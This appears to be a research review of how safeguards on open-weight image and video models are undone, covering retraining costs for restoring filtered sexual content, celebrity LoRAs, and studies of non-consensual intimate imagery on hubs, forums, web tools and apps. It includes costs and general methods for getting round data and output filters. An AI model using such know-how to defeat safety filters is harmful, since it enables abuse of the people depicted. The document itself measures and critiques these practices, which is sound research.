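Few other makers have described their failures in this much detail, and a list of only successful projects can greatly understate the cost. If only one in three attempts succeeds and each costs the same, the average cost per success is three times that of a single run. Nobody knows the true success rate for image models, but it has probably improved because this maker and others have published what went wrong.

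The maker's cost figures are also inconsistent. The maker says that the 32 processors cost $120 an hour. At the reported speed of 300 samples a second, the successful run alone would take 139 hours and cost about $16,700. Adding the $6,000 for failures gives almost $23,000, but the maker gives the total as $16,000 with failures included. One of the numbers may be a loose approximation, and there is no sign that the maker meant to mislead anyone. But nobody audits these accounts, and an error of about 40% would not be surprising in any of them.

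### Anime models and the people who paid for them

Several of the most widely reused SDXL variants are for cartoons and anime. Their makers trained them on large collections of fan art that include sexual pictures, though defeating a filter was not their main aim.

The description of one such model, *Pony Diffusion V6 XL*, lists a training set of about 2.6 million images, split roughly equally among safe, questionable and explicit, which would put the explicit share under 900,000. Its maker, AstraliteHeart, the pseudonymous founder of a small company called PurpleSmartAI, chose the images from a pool of about 10 million. AstraliteHeart later wrote in *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, a progress report on the next version, that over half of the training data was safe for work. That agrees with equal thirds only if some of the "questionable" images count as safe, which is another reason to treat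 makers' descriptions as approximate.

Subscribers to PurpleSmartAI's chat server helped pay for version 6. AstraliteHeart doesn't say in the progress report how much it cost, but calls building such models complex and costly, "which is why there are so few of them", and asks companies for money or computing power. AstraliteHeart also says that captioning the images takes as much time and as many resources as the training itself. If that holds for other projects, a figure that covers only the training run leaves out about half the time and resources needed.

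AstraliteHeart also restricted the model by leaving artists' names out of the training captions, to discourage people from using it to copy living artists' styles. Users responded with LoRAs that added styles back, and one collection became, in AstraliteHeart's words, "exceptionally popular". AstraliteHeart took this as a sign that users needed better control over style and planned to offer it in version 7 without using artists' names. This volunteer developer's experience was much like Stability AI's. A restriction made the model less useful, so users built around it and the developer looked for a compromise.

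*Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the company Onoma AI, describes how the company made the model of the same name by retraining SDXL on 7.5 million images for the first version and as many as 20 million for a later one. The published step counts imply 150 million training samples for the first version, the same as in the hobbyist's $16,000 run. At the hobbyist's speed of about 10 images a second per H100, that would take around 4,200 GPU-hours and cost about $12,500 at $3 an hour. This is only an estimate, since Onoma AI may have used different hardware and paid a different price.

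Smaller projects cost far less on the same assumptions. Park and colleagues list Animagine XL 3.1, an SDXL variant for anime trained on 2.1 million images. Its step count implies about 8.7 million samples, which would take roughly 240 GPU-hours and cost roughly $730. The amount of missing content restored by a run of that size would depend on the images used.

Onoma AI replaced the data filter with a control based on captions. It kept provocative images in the training set but made sure their captions always labeled them as provocative. The model learned to associate such content with those labels, and Park and colleagues report that keeping the labels out of prompts effectively prevented it. This could work well on a website that screens prompts, but anyone with the weights can use the labels to generate the content.

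Laxhar Lab, a group of developers, then continued training from an early release of Illustrious, so it did not need to repeat Onoma AI's work. *NoobAI-XL (NAI-XL)* describes an early version that went through the training data five times on eight H100s, the same number of processors the hobbyist had rented. Laxhar Lab says that Lanyun Cloud, a cloud-computing company, sponsored the work.

### Chroma and the top of the range

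Chroma is the only project here whose maker explicitly set out to restore what a developer's model lacked. The maker, who uses the name lodestones, started from a version of Flux.1 and described the aim in *Chroma* as "reintroducing missing anatomical concepts". It is less clear whether those concepts were missing because of a filter or some other choice about the training data, since Black Forest Labs, Flux.1's developer, documented its safeguards much more fully for later models.

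lodestones selected 5 million images from a pool of 20 million, including photographs, anime and other art. The developer also replaced an oversized part of the network, which cut the model from 12 billion parameters to 8.9 billion. That took one day on a single consumer graphics card. The training took vastly longer. Partway through, lodestones reported over 6,000 H100-hours and asked the public for donations. By the time of the release announcement, *Chroma* (2025), the total had reached about 105,000.

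At $3 an hour, 105,000 GPU-hours would cost $315,000. lodestones has not published the actual cost and may have paid a lower rate for so many hours. An anonymous donor funded the main training run and the data collection, and a company called Fictional.ai provided further support. The 105,000 GPU-hours are about 95 times what the hobbyist used and 70% of the 150,000 reported for the early Stable Diffusion model, though lodestones used faster processors.

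Chroma took at most 398 days. Black Forest Labs released Flux.1 on 1 August 2024, and by 3 September 2025 someone had reposted the announcement that Chroma was finished. To use 105,000 H100 hours in that time, the project had to run an average of at least 11 H100s day and night.

Restoring the missing content in Flux.1 was not necessarily 95 times harder than restoring it in SDXL. Chroma is more than three times as large as SDXL's denoising network, so each training step takes more compute. lodestones also wanted a general-purpose model that others could build on, changed the network's design, and trained several versions. The 105,000 hours may cover more than one of those versions, and they include work on these broader goals as well as on restoring the filtered content. A smaller project might have restored the anatomy alone in far fewer hours, but only a controlled test could establish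 how many.

### From a line of code to a year of training

The table compares these costs with what it cost users to remove other safeguards without any training. The training costs in dollars are the makers' own totals where they exist, and Chroma's is calculated at $3 per H100-hour.

| Safeguard or limit | What it took to undo | Cost to the first person |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Ignoring them | Nothing |
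| Output filter of version 1 | Changing a setting or a few lines of code | Minutes of work, no money |
| Model does not know a person's face | LoRA trained on about 20 to 200 photographs | 15 minutes to an hour, about $0.50 |
| Data filter of SDXL, one hobbyist's run | Retraining on 6.7 million images | Six days, about $3,600, plus preparation |
| Data filter of SDXL, the same hobbyist's larger run | Retraining on 13 million images | Two months of work and six days of training, about $16,000 |
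| Missing anatomy in Flux.1 | Retraining on 5 million images | At most 13 months, about $315,000 |

The largest jump in the table is from the LoRA to the first retraining, a factor of about 7,000. Data filtering is the only developer safeguard here that cost anyone serious money to undo. The expense came from computing and from the work of collecting and labelling millions of images. The price of computing can fall without any change to the model. At the $1 an hour that one supplier advertised, the hobbyist's $3,600 run would have cost about $1,100.

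Someone who wanted to restore only one kind of filtered content might not need to retrain the whole model, because a LoRA can teach general concepts, not only specific faces. The makers of large retrainings had no reason to look for the smallest change that would work, so their accounts don't show whether a smaller one would have been enough.

### Why only the first group pays

A retraining project costs the same whether one person uses the result or a million do. If N people each retrained the model separately at a cost of C dollars, they would spend N × C in total. When one person does it and uploads the file, the total is only C, and everyone except the maker gets the model for free. lodestones made this point in the announcement of Chroma, writing, "We did the heavy lifting so you don't have to."

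Hugging Face counted 43,404 downloads of the main Chroma model in one month. The $315,000 cost comes to about $7 for each of those downloads, and the figure falls every month the file stays online. The cost per user would be somewhat higher, because some people download a file more than once. The most popular models cost much less per download. Twelve of the models that Wang and colleagues studied had over a million downloads each, and at least one of them, judging by its name, was built on Illustrious. A $16,000 retraining with a million downloads costs under two cents per download.

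The makers also don't have to be rich. Subscribers, a cloud-computing company and an anonymous donor paid for different projects in this section. A cost of $300,000 would stop nearly every individual who wanted to remove a filter, but it won't protect the filter if even one sponsor is willing to pay. The sponsor's reasons may be harmless, but that matters little because other people can use the model differently. lodestones warns in *Chroma1-Base* that the model has no safety filter, may produce harmful or explicit content, and that users are responsible for what they do with it. AstraliteHeart was grateful for the models that others had derived from Pony Diffusion, "even though some uses diverge from my initial vision".

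A model can spread without its maker's consent. NovelAI, a paid service, kept its fine-tuned anime model private until someone leaked it in October 2022.

A retrained model can become the base for the next one. Onoma AI built Illustrious on SDXL, and Laxhar Lab built NoobAI on Illustrious. The ChenkinNoob team then built *ChenkinNoob XL V0.2* (2025) on NoobAI, adding pictures from as recently as November 2025, the month before its release. Neither of the later groups had to restore the content that Stability AI filtered out of SDXL in 2023, so they could spend their money on new characters and better pictures.

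Know-how accumulates in the same way. The hobbyist credits Pony Diffusion with pioneering quality ratings in captions, and NovelAI with a way of handling long prompts that nearly everyone now uses. Park and colleagues at first arranged their captions the way NovelAI did. The hobbyist published training code with both accounts of what went wrong. Someone starting a similar project today has less to invent, so even a second retraining from the original base model should be cheaper than the first.

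LoRAs benefit most from this arrangement. Onoma AI left SDXL's design unchanged when it made Illustrious, so the two models' matrices have the same shapes and a LoRA made for one will load onto the other. It may not work as well there, because retraining has changed the weights it was made to adjust. People who train LoRAs therefore have a reason to pick a base model that many others already use, and a few retrained models end up supporting large collections of add-ons. Someone with 20 photographs of a face can start from one of these models and train a LoRA on a rented graphics card for about 50 cents, without paying to restore the ability that the filter was meant to withhold.

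A data filter keeps the filtered content out until somebody finishes and uploads a good retraining. For SDXL, that took less than 11 months. AstraliteHeart's progress report, written before Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 in June 2024, describes version 6 of Pony Diffusion as already in wide use. For Flux.1, Chroma took at most 13 months. Both periods are upper limits, because less ambitious variants could have restored some of the content earlier.

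## Comparing how filtered and unfiltered generations were later used

One hobbyist restored SDXL's ability to generate sexual content for about $3,600. Stable Diffusion 2 is smaller and should have cost less to retrain, but hardly anyone seems to have done so. Most people who wanted sexual images kept using Stable Diffusion 1 or moved to SDXL.

Kamachee and colleagues used Civitai's base-model filter to find variants of each model generation, then counted how many the site classed as NSFW, which mostly means sexual.

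| Generation | Training data | Sexual variants | Ratio of sexual to other variants | Other variants (implied) | Sexual share of all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Included sexual images | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 | 17% |
| SDXL | Filtered | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 | 41% |

The last two columns follow from the two before them. For example, 37,075 divided by 0.49 gives about 75,700 other variants of version 1.

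Version 1 has 199 times as many sexual variants as version 2. Kamachee and colleagues call version 2.0 an empirical success story for data filtering, and conclude that a filter can make a model much less useful for sexual images "without eliminating broader capabilities". The same counts make the claim about broader capabilities doubtful.

### How much of the drop was specific to sexual content

People also made far fewer variants of version 2 for every other purpose. The 199-fold drop is the product of a drop in other variants and a change in the mix:

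$$\underbrace{\frac{37{,}075}{186}}_{\approx\,199} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{75{,}700}{930}}_{\approx\,81} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{0.49}{0.20}}_{\approx\,2.5}$$

If people had modified version 2 for sexual purposes in the same proportion as version 1, Civitai would have about 456 sexual variants of it instead of 186. The lower proportion explains about 270 of the missing variants. The other 36,600 or so are missing because few people modified version 2 for any purpose.

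This depends on how Kamachee and colleagues define the ratio. The table follows their label, which is sexual to non-sexual variants. If the ratio were instead the sexual share of all variants, non-sexual variants would have dropped 52-fold and the mix would have changed 3.8-fold. General unpopularity would still explain most of the difference.

The filter may still have contributed to the 81-fold drop, because it had also made portraits worse. Variant counts can't separate that effect from the effects of the new text encoder and the lost add-ons. They show only that the loss of interest went far beyond sexual content.

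Kamachee and colleagues also quote Reddit users. One wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not generate sexual content, which supports the view that the filter drove users away. Another called it "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content", but the problems with celebrities and artists probably had more to do with the text encoder than the filter.

The gap in images was even larger. Searches of Civitai for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" returned at least 179,345 hits for version 1 and 128 for version 2, a ratio of about 1,400. The true ratio may be higher, because the site stops counting at 100,000 results and the "nsfw" search for version 1 exceeded that limit. But an image that matches two of the terms presumably counts twice.

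That comes to about 4.8 image hits per sexual variant for version 1 and 0.7 for version 2, so even the few sexual variants of version 2 seem to have had little use. Without a matching count of ordinary images, we cannot tell whether people avoided version 2 for sexual images or posted few images of any kind made with it.

### Timing and the choice of website

The sexual share of images on Civitai also rose, from 56% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024, according to an earlier study cited by Wagner and Cetinic (2025) in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. The ratio of sexual to other images more than doubled in those six months, from about 1.3 to 2.7.

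If variants followed a similar trend, a later generation would have a higher ratio regardless of its training data. SDXL's ratio is only 1.4 times that of version 1, so the trend could explain the whole difference. It could also explain part of version 2's low ratio. People probably made most variants of version 2 in the months after its release, before the site's content shifted, while they kept modifying version 1 for years. The 2.5-fold change in the mix may therefore overstate how much the filter discouraged sexual variants.

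Version 2 also looks less neglected in other data. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 LoRAs on a large, unnamed hosting platform. The paper develops a way to recognise abusive LoRAs without generating any images, but its survey covers LoRAs for all purposes. Version 1.5 was the base for 4.0% of them, and versions 2 and 3 together were the base for 2.0%.

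On Civitai, the counts by Kamachee and colleagues imply about 100 variants of version 1 for each variant of version 2. On the platform that Africa and colleagues studied, the ratio would be four to one if version 2 made up half of that 2.0%. Civitai's users may have been unusually quick to reject a model that was bad at generating sexual images. The 199-fold figure comes from one website, so it shouldn't be read as a general measure of what filtering achieves.

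### SDXL, the filtered model that people did repair

SDXL also had filtered training data, yet it has about 100 times as many sexual variants as version 2 and a higher ratio than version 1. If filtering alone had kept people from making sexual variants of version 2, it should have had a similar effect on SDXL.

The count for SDXL may be too low. Wang and colleagues explain that hubs list Pony Diffusion, Illustrious and NoobAI as separate base models, although all three are retrained versions of SDXL. A search restricted to "SDXL" can therefore miss most of its descendants.

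Their own census, which runs to May 2026, shows how many. They searched eight hubs for models whose makers advertise uses that at least one hub prohibits or restricts, which takes in copyrighted characters and violence as well as sexual content. Of the models they found, 14,246 belong to the SDXL family:

| Base model | Models found |
|---|---|
| Illustrious | 7,917 |
| Pony Diffusion | 4,779 |
| SDXL as Stability AI released it | 1,341 |
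| NoobAI | 209 |

About 91% of the family therefore starts from one of the three retrained models. We would expect this if a few groups pay to restore the missing content and everyone else builds on the result. But the three models are also better at anime, and many people would have chosen them for that reason alone, so the figure isn't proof. Wang and colleagues also count every version and every copy on another hub separately, which inflates the totals for popular models.

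The census has only 11 models based on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which was almost as neglected as version 2. Stability AI says it filtered the training data for 3.5 too. So of the three filtered generations, people repaired only the one they liked.

Another possible explanation for SDXL is that its filter was looser and left less to repair. The filter's cut-off is unpublished, and *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), a study of how safety and bias changed between versions, lists SDXL's training data as proprietary, so outsiders can't rule this out.

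### Whether abandonment counts as success

Stability AI could reasonably regard version 2 as a success, because it contributed almost nothing to the supply of sexual variants. Anyone who makes sexual images with version 1.5 is using a model that Runway published. Kamachee and colleagues are mainly concerned with what developers contribute to harm, and the filter worked by that standard. They also argue that extra obstacles reduce misuse even when determined people can get past them.

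It is much harder to see a benefit for people who appear in non-consensual imagery, because people could still get the unfiltered model and kept using it. Hawkins and colleagues found that more than two years after its release, version 1.5 had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, nearly three times as many as Flux.1-dev, the main downloadable version of Flux.1.

Judging the filter in version 2 properly would require knowing what the people it frustrated would have done if version 1.5 had not been available. Some might have given up. Others would have had a strong reason to retrain version 2, and the costs of the SDXL projects suggest that they could have afforded to. SDXL is the closest available test, because going back to version 1.5 meant giving up SDXL's better pictures, and people did restore the content in SDXL.

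Version 2 is weak evidence about durability, since few people seriously tried to undo its filter. It does suggest that a filter works best when the model's other features don't give people enough reason to undo it. Developers can't rely on that, because they release models hoping people will want them.

### Ten video models in 2025

Kamachee and colleagues then made a similar comparison for ten families of open-weight video models. A family means one developer's named series of models together with everything derived from it. They searched for each name in three places:

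- On Reddit, they counted results in three general forums about AI images and video and in three sexual ones, each with over 100,000 members.
- On Civitai and a site that archives its models, they searched for models with the adult-content filter off and then on. The difference between the two counts was the number of sexual models.
- For videos on Civitai, they used three explicit search terms to find sexual ones and an empty search with the adult filter on to find the rest.

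They then worked out each family's share of all the sexual results and its share of all the others, and divided the first by the second:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{family's share of sexual results}}{\text{family's share of other results}}$$

A ratio above 1 means a family is more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere. Alibaba's Wan 2.x, for example, had 40.08% of the sexual results on Reddit and 15.79% of the others, a ratio of 2.54. The ratio for image models used raw counts instead, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

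| Model family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai | Did the developer report data filtering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | Yes |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | – | No |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | No |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | No |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 0.46 | – | – | No |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 0.30 | 0.71 | – | No |
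| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | Yes |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | – | Yes |
| SeedVR2 | 0.00 | 0.82 | – | No |

Wan is the only family above 1 in all three places. It had 62% of the sexual models and 94% of the sexual videos. But it also had 91% of the other videos on Civitai, so its large share of the sexual videos there is mostly due to its general popularity, much as with Stable Diffusion 1. The Reddit figures are better evidence that people favour it for sexual content in particular.

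Most of the other ratios are too unstable to rank the models. LTX-Video, for example, scores 0.04 on Reddit and 2.33 among models on the hubs. This may be partly due to the search terms, since "Cosmos" and "mochi" are ordinary words that could appear in unrelated posts. The families also do different jobs. SeedVR2 restores existing video and Stable Virtual Camera produces new views of a scene, so neither is an obvious choice for making sexual videos from a prompt.

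Kamachee and colleagues also checked Grok Imagine, a closed video generator from xAI that deliberately allows sexual content. It accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussion in their Reddit sample, but its ratio was 0.58, against 1.39 for Wan in the same comparison. (Wan's figure differs from the one in the table because each ratio depends on which other models are included.) Allowing sexual videos was evidently not enough for a service to become known mainly for them.

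### Checking the proxy against actual abuse

These counts measure sexual content, most of which doesn't show a real person. Searching for non-consensual intimate imagery itself would raise legal and ethical problems, so Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's use for sexual content tracks its use for that imagery. They acknowledge that cartoons weaken this assumption, but they found no sign that any of the ten video model families was used disproportionately for cartoons.

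The problem is more serious for image models. In the census by Wang and colleagues, about three-quarters of the 23,947 models advertised sexual content, but only 5,934 advertised it in a realistic style and 935 offered the likeness of a real person. Civitai had banned models of real people a year before the census ended, so the last figure was probably once higher. People can also use a general sexual variant for abuse by combining it with a LoRA of a face. Even so, SDXL's high ratio partly reflects a large audience for sexual anime, so it does not show that SDXL is more prone to abuse than version 1 by the same margin.

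Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, provide a more direct check. They collected 41 days of posts between January and March 2026 from an anonymous forum where people request and share intimate imagery of real people. They identified 24,105 abusive items, including 8,203 videos. For the videos and the fully generated images, they used a commercial detector to estimate which model made each one. They left out 2,363 edited photographs because the detector often classifies such pictures as real.

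The detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo, which came second. That supports what the search results indicated about Wan, but not what they indicated about Stable Video Diffusion. Stable Video Diffusion had 45.51% of the sexual results on Reddit, more than Wan, yet it can't have made more than 7.3% of the forum's videos. Its Reddit figure may largely reflect earlier use, because it dates from 2023 and search results accumulate over the years.

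Cui and colleagues attribute 42.4% of the fully generated images to Stable Diffusion models, including SDXL, and 15.3% to Flux. They attribute 36.4% of those showing celebrities and 18.2% of those showing other people to SDXL alone. These attributions are estimates from a program, and the data cover a narrow forum and a short period. Still, they show that SDXL's filter did not prevent people from using it for abuse, however one interprets the variant counts on Civitai.

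### What Wan's developer said about its filter

Alibaba's technical report, *Wan* (2025), covers the removal of sexual material in one sentence. It says that an internal safety model scored all the training data and that the company used the scores to filter out inappropriate content. It doesn't give the cut-off or the amount removed. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and got no reply.

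They conclude that the filter was not a strong safeguard. That seems to describe the outcome correctly, but the reason is less clear. The filter may have been lax from the start, like the 0.98 cut-off in Stable Diffusion 2.1, or it may have been strict and users trained the content back in. Cui and colleagues point out that people can fine-tune Wan to produce sexual content, and Civitai hosts thousands of LoRAs for video models, many of them sexual.

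Wan can also animate an existing photograph, so a user doesn't have to train it on a person's face first. Filtering sexual content out of the training data does nothing to prevent this use of a person's likeness. Cui and colleagues think this feature helps explain why 60% of the forum's videos showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 53% of its images.

The developers of CogVideoX, Cosmos and Mochi 1 also reported filtering. All three families had low ratios on Reddit, but so did several families whose developers did not report any. Ten models that differ in age, quality and purpose are too few to show whether filtering made a difference.

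### How little the developers disclosed

Kamachee and colleagues checked the ten families' technical reports for filtering of training data, safety training or protection against tampering, tests for sexual output, a staged release, and any mention of non-consensual intimate imagery in the licence.

| Subject | Developers who mentioned it | Most detail that any of them gave |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 4 of 10 | Less than a paragraph |
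| Safety training or protection against tampering | 1 of 10 | At least a paragraph |
| Tests for sexual output | 1 of 10 | Less than a paragraph |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 | – |
| Intimate imagery in the licence | 5 of 10 | At least a paragraph |

The developers of LTX-Video and SeedVR2 mentioned none of the five. Only the developer of Cosmos described changing the model after training to make it safer. The survey covered only documents in English, and some developers may have published more in another language. Developers can also filter data without writing about it, so these figures are a better measure of disclosure than of safety.

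Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one short reply, in which the makers of CogVideoX said they had done some filtering and testing but did not say how much. No developer reported fine-tuning its own model on sexual content to find out how easily the ability came back. That test would have taken few resources for a company that had just trained a video model, and it would have shown whether a filter like Wan's was weak from the start or failed only after users retrained the model.

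## Who makes and uses the modified models

By the end of 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 variants tagged "celebrity", nearly all meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. About 2,800 accounts had uploaded them, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Studies of other hubs and forums show the same imbalance. A few thousand people make the variants, far more people use them, and many others now use websites and phone apps that require no knowledge of models.

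### Models of real people on Civitai

Hawkins and colleagues collected the tags, descriptions and download counts of every variant with the celebrity tag. They generated no pictures, for ethical reasons. Four in five of these variants were LoRAs.

A minority of the accounts uploaded most of the variants. One account had uploaded 975, while 1,397 of the 2,804 accounts had uploaded just one each. The other half had therefore uploaded about 33,000 variants, or 96% of the total.

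Money from Civitai can't have been much of an incentive for makers. Users can tip them in the site's virtual currency, but all the celebrity variants together had earned about $1,500, or four cents per variant. Recognition may matter more. Wei and colleagues examined 87,000 models and two million images on Civitai and found that makers of abusive content often became more prominent on the site, according to a summary in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

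Downloads were less concentrated, with the 100 most popular celebrity variants accounting for about 1.4 million, or a tenth of the total. Of those 100, 97 imitated women, one a man and two groups. Some of the people in the wider collection were barely public figures. More than 1,000 variants had Instagram tags, and one of these imitated someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The tags are a poor guide to how people used these variants. Makers tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai barred explicit pictures of real people, which gave makers a reason to avoid explicit labels. Download counts are also a poor guide, since one download can lead to thousands of abusive pictures or none.

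Hawkins and colleagues also labelled by hand the subjects of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants from Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of the variants imitated real people, and 96% of those imitated women. Flux variants imitated real people much more often (29%) than Stable Diffusion variants did (7%). By December 2024, about 44% of the Flux LoRAs on Civitai imitated real people.

The gap between the two families is probably smaller than it looks, because the sample included only variants with the family's name in their title. In 2023, makers of celebrity LoRAs had little reason to mention Stable Diffusion, since almost everyone used it. By late 2024, makers had to tell users when a LoRA was for Flux. The sample also left out variants with few downloads. It contains only about 1,900 Civitai variants depicting real people, roughly 5% of the number with the celebrity tag.

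Uploads of all celebrity variants, whatever their titles, also jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux.1, and reached almost 2,400 in December. This is better evidence that Flux.1 increased the supply. Flux.1's gaps in anatomy evidently didn't deter these makers, who needed a model that was good at faces.

Wagner and Cetinic reached almost the same total in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, using a different label. Civitai had flagged 33,804 LoRAs and similar add-ons as depicting a "person of interest", about 15% of all add-ons on the site. They had three language models identify the subjects and kept the names on which at least two agreed, which left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group, and among women, performers in pornography came second. The method works only for people with a public record, so it would have missed a LoRA of someone's classmate.

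The same study covers 40.6 million images that users posted on Civitai. The share that the site rated unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That may overstate the amount of explicit material, because in at least one analysis Wagner and Cetinic count everything above the mildest rating, including images of revealing clothing. The upward trend agrees with earlier work by Palmini and colleagues, who found a strong preference for explicit content in six million prompts from the site.

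### The makers on eight hubs

The census by Wang and colleagues covers more sites and more kinds of misuse. They searched with 99 terms taken from the hubs' rules and had GPT-5 classify each model by its description. In a sample of 500 models, GPT-5's classifications were 90% accurate when measured against the judgments of two human experts.

Of the 23,947 variants found, 22,806 were LoRAs and 1,141 were full models. They came from 7,372 accounts, an average of about three each, though 14 accounts had more than 100. Some people probably have accounts on several hubs, so there may be fewer makers than accounts. Three groups of base models (Illustrious, Pony Diffusion and the first two generations of Stable Diffusion) account for 79% of the variants whose makers named a base.

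This census includes 935 variants of real people, while Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439. Civitai's later ban explains part of the gap. The search terms probably explain much of the rest, because they were designed to find models advertised for a prohibited use, and many celebrity variants are advertised with only a name.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the variants could do what their makers promised. They compared 170 variants, covering every kind of misuse in the census, with 18 base models on 34 harmful prompts. Another AI model scored the harmfulness of each picture from 1 to 5.

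| Models and prompts | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Base models, all prompts | 3.07 |
| Variants, all prompts | 3.12 |
| Variants, prompts matching their advertised use | 3.42 |
| The same, with the maker's recommended keywords | 3.49 |

The variants were more harmful than their base models mainly at the tasks they were made for, and even there the difference was modest. The comparison may understate the effect of modification, because the census treats Illustrious and Pony Diffusion as base models, so some of the baselines probably already had sexual content restored. The prompts also covered subjects such as violence and political misinformation, which a filter for sexual images would not have removed. A test of what users added to Stability AI's filtered models would have to use the original SDXL as the baseline and measure only sexual content.

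In the census, only 45 of the 1,141 full models included the output filter, and the makers of eight of those explained how to turn it off. People who publish models of this kind therefore rarely choose to include a filter, but the figures don't show how many removed one, because some of the models without it may have come from base models that never had it.

### Paying someone else to make a variant

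People who can't make a variant themselves can pay someone else to do it. Civitai let users post requests with rewards attached, and Ghosh and colleagues analysed 4,847 of them from October 2023 to January 2025. They classed a request as sexual or otherwise adult if Civitai had rated any of its example pictures R or above, or if the text asked for such content.

LoRAs were requested most often, with 2,984 requests compared with 1,475 for finished images, so most requests were for a reusable tool. Adult content made up 48% of all requests and had passed half of weekly requests by September 2024.

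The payments were small, averaging $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for others. Recorded payments totaled about $27,000, but the real total was higher because some buyers also paid makers privately. The computing for a LoRA can cost as little as 50 cents, so a buyer who pays $6 is mostly paying for the maker's time and skill.

Ghosh and colleagues identified 323 requests for the likeness of a real person. The subject was a woman in 289 of them and a man in 31. Only 24 openly asked for adult content, but people can later use a LoRA ordered with non-sexual example pictures to make intimate ones. In four cases, the buyer claimed to be the person or the person's spouse, and nobody else on the site could check.

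Demand was less concentrated than supply. The most active fifth of buyers posted 56% of the requests for real people, while half the accounts that uploaded celebrity variants produced 96% of them. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, although some still appeared afterwards.

### How beginners learn to make intimate images

Hubs show who publishes models, but not what people do with them. Two studies from 2026 looked at forums where users share non-consensual intimate imagery and the tools for making it.

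For *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues collected 282,154 comments from an anonymous forum over 165 days in 2025 and analysed only the text. They labelled 400 posts by hand, then trained a program to classify the rest by what the poster was doing, such as sharing a picture, asking for one or explaining how to make one. The program recognised posters' roles fairly well but particular actions less reliably.

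Forum users made 17,702 requests for pictures, of which 62 (about 0.4%) were successful. Other requests, mainly for tools and information to help make pictures, succeeded around 30 times as often. Subtracting the picture requests from the study's totals leaves 8,821 of these, of which 921 (about 10%) were successful.

Only 1.3% of posts taught or supplied tools, but these drew more replies on average than other kinds of post. Guides that users reposted in each new discussion led to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women and none of men. When one user asked about making images of people they knew, another said the same guide would work and claimed to have made LoRAs of every girl they knew.

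Medeiros and colleagues traced how people learned by following the 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 172 shared generated images, and 71 of the 172 had first appeared in another role, usually just chatting. Before posting their first images, 40 of the 71 had been in contact with someone who taught or supplied tools.

This fits the idea that experts train new makers, but it isn't strong evidence that the teaching caused the change. People who post a lot are more likely both to run into teachers and to share images eventually. The study would need to report how many of the users who never shared images had the same contact. Some of the 71 may also have been making images all along without posting them. More than 95% of posts were anonymous, so the named users may not be typical.

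Cui and colleagues studied a different part of an anonymous forum, one meant for requests, and found a small group of regular suppliers. In 41 days, 61 named users each posted at least five abusive items. Together they posted 4,981 items, or 20.7% of the total, and the most active one posted 780. Most posts were anonymous, so the count may have missed other prolific suppliers. Seventeen of the 61 gave practical advice on making such images. Some also used their free work to attract paying customers.

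In this setting, 22.6% of 16,876 requests succeeded, compared with 0.4% on the other board. Part of the difference is real, because suppliers came to the request board to take orders. But the studies also measured success differently. Medeiros and colleagues looked for a direct reply with a picture, while Cui and colleagues counted a request as answered if any abusive item in the same discussion showed the same person. The second method can count coincidental matches, particularly for celebrities, though it misses pictures where the face is unclear.

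Three-quarters of the requests were for people who were not celebrities, but most identifiable subjects on the hubs are famous, because many people might use a public model of a famous person. A LoRA of a private person is useful mainly to people who know them, and those people have no reason to publish it.

### Tools that need no skill

People no longer need to learn how to run a model in order to use one. Hugging Face users can set up small web apps, called Spaces, that let visitors run a model from a browser. In June 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that the site ranked as most relevant. Its staff uploaded an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and asked each model, in one plain sentence, to undress the person. According to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), seven of the top nine did so.

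Nine tools are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the site, and the highest-ranked ones may not be typical. But they are the ones visitors are most likely to find, and the testers did not try to trick the tools. The audit also looked at moderation more broadly, and 3% of tools had any, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. In the full report, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) caution that a language model made some of the judgements and that private Spaces were out of scope.

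The finding matters for durability because a Space runs on a server, where visitors can't remove an output filter, so Hugging Face or the Space's maker could have relied on one of the simplest safeguards. Two days after WIRED reported the audit, a letter to Hugging Face on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited the result. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and flags those that can produce such images.

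Phone apps reach people who have never heard of Hugging Face. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores, and 109 could produce sexual images of a real person, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). Many were advertised as harmless fun. Priyadarshini's *A hidden network of nudifying tools was found lurking* (2026) reports on an investigation that found explicit image generators hidden in hundreds of other apps, including pet-photo editors and language tutors.

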